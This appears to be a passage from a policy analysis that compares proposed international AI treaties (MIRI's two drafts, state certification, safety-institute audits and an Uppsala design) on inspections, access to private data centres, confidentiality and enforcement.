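The book draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with its own inspectors. Under Article III, a 15-seat council oversees the agency, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. Under Article VII, governments accept "continuous on-site verification", which can include resident inspectors, cameras and power measurements. Governments report each supervised training run to the agency before the run starts. The run can go ahead if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, though the agency can extend this deadline.

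In the November draft, the council initially consists of the United States and China. Member states carry out the inspections themselves, and a technical body coordinates their work. Article IV(2)(b) requires American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve each supervised run in writing, and either side can refuse. A Finnish company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP in Finland would need permission from both the United States and China, and Finland would have no vote.

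MIRI's reason is that the two leading AI powers will want to check each other and won't rely on an international agency's conclusions. That is plausible, but the arrangement requires much more of other countries. MIRI expects them to join because of the two powers' influence, the promise of access to chips and, if necessary, sanctions. This invites the charge of coercion discussed earlier.

Article IX also allows auditors to work inside companies whose research is hard to tell apart from banned work. The agency provides these auditors in the book draft, but the United States and China provide them in the November draft, so Chinese auditors could work inside an American developer. American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers, whose home government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. A researcher might be less willing to accuse her employer or her government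 with an official from that government in the room.

### Challenge inspections

Article X(3) covers sites that a government hasn't declared or is suspected of misusing. In the book draft, Article X lets a majority of the council approve a challenge inspection, and no state has a veto. The November draft requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of its council stops it.

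Once the council approves the inspection, the host state has 24 hours to grant access, compared with about five days in the chemical system. Meanwhile, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. These searches would close a gap in the chemical rules, which would let an employee walk out with a model on a small drive. They would need support in national law, especially if foreign officials carried them out.

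Both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors. The agency or technical body keeps lists of approved inspectors, which should save time, but neither draft sets a minimum length for the lists or a deadline for agreeing on them. A government could obstruct every inspection by approving nobody. The Chemical Weapons Convention at least bars states from objecting to inspectors at the last minute.

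Each country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, whatever its size. This limit matters more for hidden clusters than for declared ones, which inspectors monitor continuously. If a government hid a cluster in one of 200 similar industrial buildings, inspectors choosing at random would have a 10% chance of finding it in a year, though a tip from an employee or a satellite image would improve the odds. The council can raise the limit by a majority in the book draft, but the November draft requires consensus, so a suspected superpower could block an increase.

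### When a private owner refuses

Neither draft explains how inspectors would enter a site if its owner refused. Article X(3) requires "the nation in which the site is present" to grant access but leaves the method to that nation. Article IX requires governments to pass laws penalizing banned research, but it doesn't require penalties for obstructing inspectors. In its notes, MIRI cites the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for regulating private industry.

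The notes also suggest that the United States could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes, to bring chips into monitored sites. The government would have to pay fair compensation, about $1.5 billion for the 50,000 chips in the earlier example. A purchase on that scale might help reorganise the industry over several months, but it wouldn't give an inspector access to a site within 24 hours.

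A company's court challenge could therefore put even a cooperative government in breach of the treaty. Article XI lets the government explain itself, but it doesn't distinguish a state that is fighting the company from one that is using the company's resistance as an excuse. The rule for states that sponsor seabed mining would work better. Under it, a state would comply if it had passed an adequate entry law and enforced it promptly, and the company would face the penalties for any remaining delay.

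Article IV also lets the agency or technical body order a pause in a training run if monitoring reveals worrying behaviour. It doesn't specify who receives the order, though one extra sentence in the treaty would settle this. If the order goes to the government, the run continues until an official acts, but if it goes to the developer, this is the strongest power over companies in either draft.

Article VII(1)(d) of the November draft mentions equipment on the chips that would let the council disable them remotely, without the cooperation of the owner or the host state, if it couldn't verify compliance. MIRI thinks good versions of this equipment are probably two to five years away, and someone would still have to install it in existing chips.

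Employees get more attention than owners. Article X(2) cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop someone from reporting a violation, forbids employers and governments from retaliating, and requires members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If her country's law gave effect to the article, it would protect an engineer who brought logs to the inspectors, but it wouldn't require an unwilling engineer to hand them over.

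### Sites in other countries

Each government must declare the clusters within its jurisdiction, so a data centre is the host state's responsibility even if a foreign company owns it. The drafts are less clear about training runs. Article IV requires each government to report runs by any entity within its jurisdiction, but Article II doesn't define "jurisdiction". If a developer in one country trains a model in another, each government could assume the other would report the run.

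Article VIII deals with this problem better for banned research. It forbids governments from funding, hosting, supervising or otherwise assisting it. MIRI gives the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Each government would be responsible for stopping its part of the work. A similar rule for inspections would require each government to produce the records it could reach.

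Article VI would normally prevent countries outside the treaty from buying AI chips from members, but they could still rent monitored chips in member states. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its legal status complicates joining treaties. MIRI suggests copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear sites, which the IAEA inspects under an agreement that also involves the United States.

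In its notes on withdrawal, MIRI mentions that countries could put important AI infrastructure in a third country. As a safeguard, this host state could confiscate a country's infrastructure if that country left the treaty. If the United States and China both kept large clusters in Switzerland, for example, Swiss police could close either country's clusters. Both powers would then have strong reason to pressure Switzerland, which might not want to be the host.

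### Secrets

Under Article IV of the book draft, agency staff can view training data only under supervision, and the system records who has viewed what. The agency keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation, in which case it gives all members enough information to judge for themselves.

The November draft adds that inspectors may not take data or storage devices away from a training site. But under Article X(4), the technical body passes everything it receives to the United States and China and "does not filter or withhold information". A French developer's training code could therefore reach the governments of two countries whose companies compete with that developer. Article X(4) is also hard to reconcile with Article X(3), which instructs challenge inspectors to report only what is relevant to the treaty.

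The danger of leaks is smaller than it would be today, because the November draft limits supervised runs to methods on an approved list, so inspectors would see fewer novel techniques. The code and data could still be valuable, and MIRI's November paper acknowledges that verification risks leaking sensitive information.

### From a complaint to an air strike

If one member suspects another of a breach, Article XI gives the accused government 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then investigate and, if it finds a violation, require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. In the November draft, the United States and China would presumably both have to agree to such a finding, so each could block a finding against itself, much as it can veto resolutions in the UN Security Council.

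Under Article XII, any member may take "Protective Actions" on its own if there is credible evidence that someone is breaking the rules in order to build superintelligence. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and, as a last resort, bombing a data centre. The council reviews the action afterwards. MIRI argues that the threat of such actions is central to deterrence and that stating it openly lets the treaty limit it.

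The drafts rely on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many lawyers would deny that a training run is one. Members could agree not to treat a strike as aggression, but that agreement would not bind countries outside the treaty. Article XII also applies to a "State or other actor", so it could in principle cover an attack on a private data centre whose own government was trying to get inside. A refusal to admit inspectors does not by itself show a plan to build superintelligence. Iraq, for example, obstructed weapons inspectors before 2003 even though it had no stockpiles of banned weapons.

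### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed a much less intrusive system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would certify that a country regulates AI to an agreed standard, and the country's own regulator would deal with its companies. They borrowed the idea from the international bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering, which set standards for governments to apply.

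If a developer turns away its national regulator, the regulator uses national law to get in, with a warrant if necessary. The international organisation becomes involved only if the country's system isn't working, in which case the country could lose its certificate. Certified countries would then ban imports of products made with that country's AI, and could also stop selling it advanced chips.

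Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade bans a condition of keeping a certificate. Normally, each government is tempted to let others bear the cost of sanctions. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own access to the market, so states could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

Withdrawing a country's certificate over one company's defiance would hurt every exporter there that uses AI, including firms that had always cooperated. A fair assessor would look at whether the regulator had enough power and used it, and would not withdraw the certificate because a company had delayed a single visit.

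If a developer in a certified country trained its model in an uncertified one, customs officers would need a rule on which country the AI came from. Counting the host state, where the training took place, would stop developers from moving their training to places with no inspections. The developer's home state would also matter, because the people and the code are there. The safest rule would require both states to have certificates.

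The proposal covers only civilian AI and excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as defence and intelligence. It therefore would not cover the second block of chips in the earlier example whenever a defence ministry directs its use. Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to take longer and think civilian rules could be a useful test.

In 2025, Haydn Belfield proposed an International AI Agency that would monitor national regulation. Countries without a certified system would be unable to import advanced chips. He expected such institutions to develop gradually, over years or even decades.

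### Audits by safety institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and adds its own, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers who train a model with more than a certain amount of computation would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

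The network would be quicker to set up than a new agency, because several countries already have such institutes. But stopping a model's training requires authority that testing it by agreement with its developer doesn't, and each country would need to give its institute that authority by law. If the British and Japanese institutes wanted to pause a training run in Texas, American officials would still have to enforce the decision.

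The auditors' judgement is another weak point. Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's institute has said its evaluations can't certify that a system is safe. They also describe a disagreement over the burden of proof. Luca Righetti looks for tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that it is safe.

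If the institute has to prove that a project is dangerous, the developer can weaken the case by refusing access and withholding evidence. Requiring the developer to prove safety before continuing would give inspectors much more influence without any new power to enter buildings, because keeping auditors out would halt the developer's own project. This rule would still need a regulator able to shut down the chips.

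The proposals reviewed also disagree about which training runs to cover. Their lowest thresholds range from 10²¹ FLOP, suggested by Miotti and Wasil, to 10²⁵ FLOP, suggested by the campaign group PauseAI. All would cover the declared run in the earlier example. Several would allow the largest permitted runs only in an international laboratory. Inspectors would then not need access to a private developer's site for that work, because the international body would be the developer. They would still have to look for unauthorised runs elsewhere, and the laboratory would need an agreement with its host country.

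### Sixty years of inspection rules

In 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, dating from 1959 to 2015, to see which kinds of inspectors states had chosen. In treaties between two countries, 95% of mechanisms relied on the countries' own inspectors and 4.9% used inspectors from an international institution. In treaties with more members, 47.4% used inspectors from an international institution, probably because it is much harder for a hundred governments to organise visits to each other than for two.

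These figures support the agency in MIRI's book draft more than they support the November draft, which uses the inspection arrangements of a two-country treaty for a worldwide one. The support is modest because more than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties didn't use institutional inspectors. The figures also cover only what states agreed to, and don't measure whether the mechanisms caught cheating.

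The database contains ten promises not to interfere with other countries' satellites and similar surveillance, all from two-country treaties, plus seven bans on concealment. Both MIRI drafts put these promises into a treaty open to all countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would consider that new and useful, but MIRI cites the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which has many members, as a precedent. The discrepancy may come from which treaties the database includes or how the researchers classified their terms.

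Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national ones. Based on this finding, the Uppsala team proposes a global network that would first monitor electricity data, chip exports, cloud use and any data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit sites when something looked wrong or a member asked, and would visit the most important sites routinely. The system would also include the automatic trigger for challenge inspections described earlier.

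An automatic trigger can send inspectors to a data centre, but it doesn't make the owner let them in. The proposal has no rule for private owners, sites abroad or refusals, and it lists access as an unresolved question. Much of the monitoring also depends on private firms. A utility or cloud provider may need a legal order before it can release customers' data, so the host state may have to act even before the first visit.

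### Inspecting the regulator or the company

The best argument for inspecting national regulators rather than developers is that foreign officials would rarely need to see a developer's code. Trager and colleagues expect this to reassure the countries with leading laboratories. They also expect national regulators to respond faster to violations. Inspecting regulators also avoids much of the legal difficulty described earlier, because a national regulator can use its own country's courts and police. Poorer countries that lack experts could invite the international organisation to monitor companies for them.

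The case for direct inspection is that the government itself may be at fault. Its regulator might protect a company that the government regards as a national asset, or lack the skill to notice that the company's records are false. The regulator's paperwork could be in order in either case. Most of the Chinese audits that American inspectors reviewed in 2022 had serious shortcomings, even though China had its own regulators.

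Certification would probably be enough for countries that have few data centres and aren't competing to lead in AI. It would be too weak for the United States and China, because neither is likely to trust the other's regulator to rule out a secret training run. A treaty could leave routine work to national regulators and give international inspectors the right to join them on randomly chosen visits. The inspectors would then be checking both the regulator and the company, and officials with national powers would already be present.

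### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

Most of these proposals borrow from nuclear or chemical inspection, and critics object that AI is too different. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour borrowing but describe some of the difficulties. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors who find chips must still determine whether what they produced is dangerous. AI also changes every six to 24 months, while the chemical treaty's inspection rules have largely held up since 1997.

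Inspectors already account for materials with ordinary uses, such as reactor fuel and thiodiglycol. An AI inspectorate could count chips and computation in a similar way, at least while advanced models need large clusters, so the objection that chips have civilian uses is weaker than it seems.

A more serious objection is that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. According to MIRI's November paper, the computation needed has fallen about threefold each year. Four years at that rate would reduce it by a factor of 81, so a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP, or two years on an undeclared cluster of 16 chips, would take the same cluster nine days.

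MIRI's proposal would let technical staff lower the thresholds quickly and would ban research that makes training more efficient. Lower thresholds would eventually bring ordinary computers under inspection, which MIRI considers undesirable and perhaps impossible. The research ban could prevent this, but it would be much harder to verify than the number of chips, because a few people can do such research without a data centre.

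The nuclear comparison is more useful for the legal side of inspection than the technical side. Declarations, access duties and limits on what inspectors may see can work for chips as they do for uranium, but the thresholds would need constant revision. The comparison is also little help with private ownership, because nuclear operators are used to strict licences, while most data centre owners have never needed a government's permission to run their machines.

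The table compares the two MIRI drafts with state certification and the Uppsala design. Roman numerals refer to articles.

| | MIRI book draft (2025) | MIRI November draft (2025) | State certification (2023) | Uppsala design (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | States (IV, V) | States (IV, V) | States that want a certificate | Treaty members |
| Who enters the site | The agency's inspectors (VII, X) | Member states' inspectors, with the US and China approving supervised runs (IV, VII, X) | National regulators, or international staff if the state invites them | Inspectors from a new organisation |
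| How a private owner is compelled | National law, with no rule on refused entry | National law, and possibly remote shutdown (VII) | National regulator and courts | No rule |
| How secrets are protected | The agency keeps reports confidential unless it finds a breach (IV) | Data stays on site (IV), but the US and China see everything the technical body receives (X) | Foreign inspectors normally stay out | No rule |
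| What follows a refusal | Council vote, sanctions, force as a last resort (XI, XII) | The same, but the US or China can block the council (III, XI, XII) | Loss of certificate, import bans, possible chip controls | No rule |
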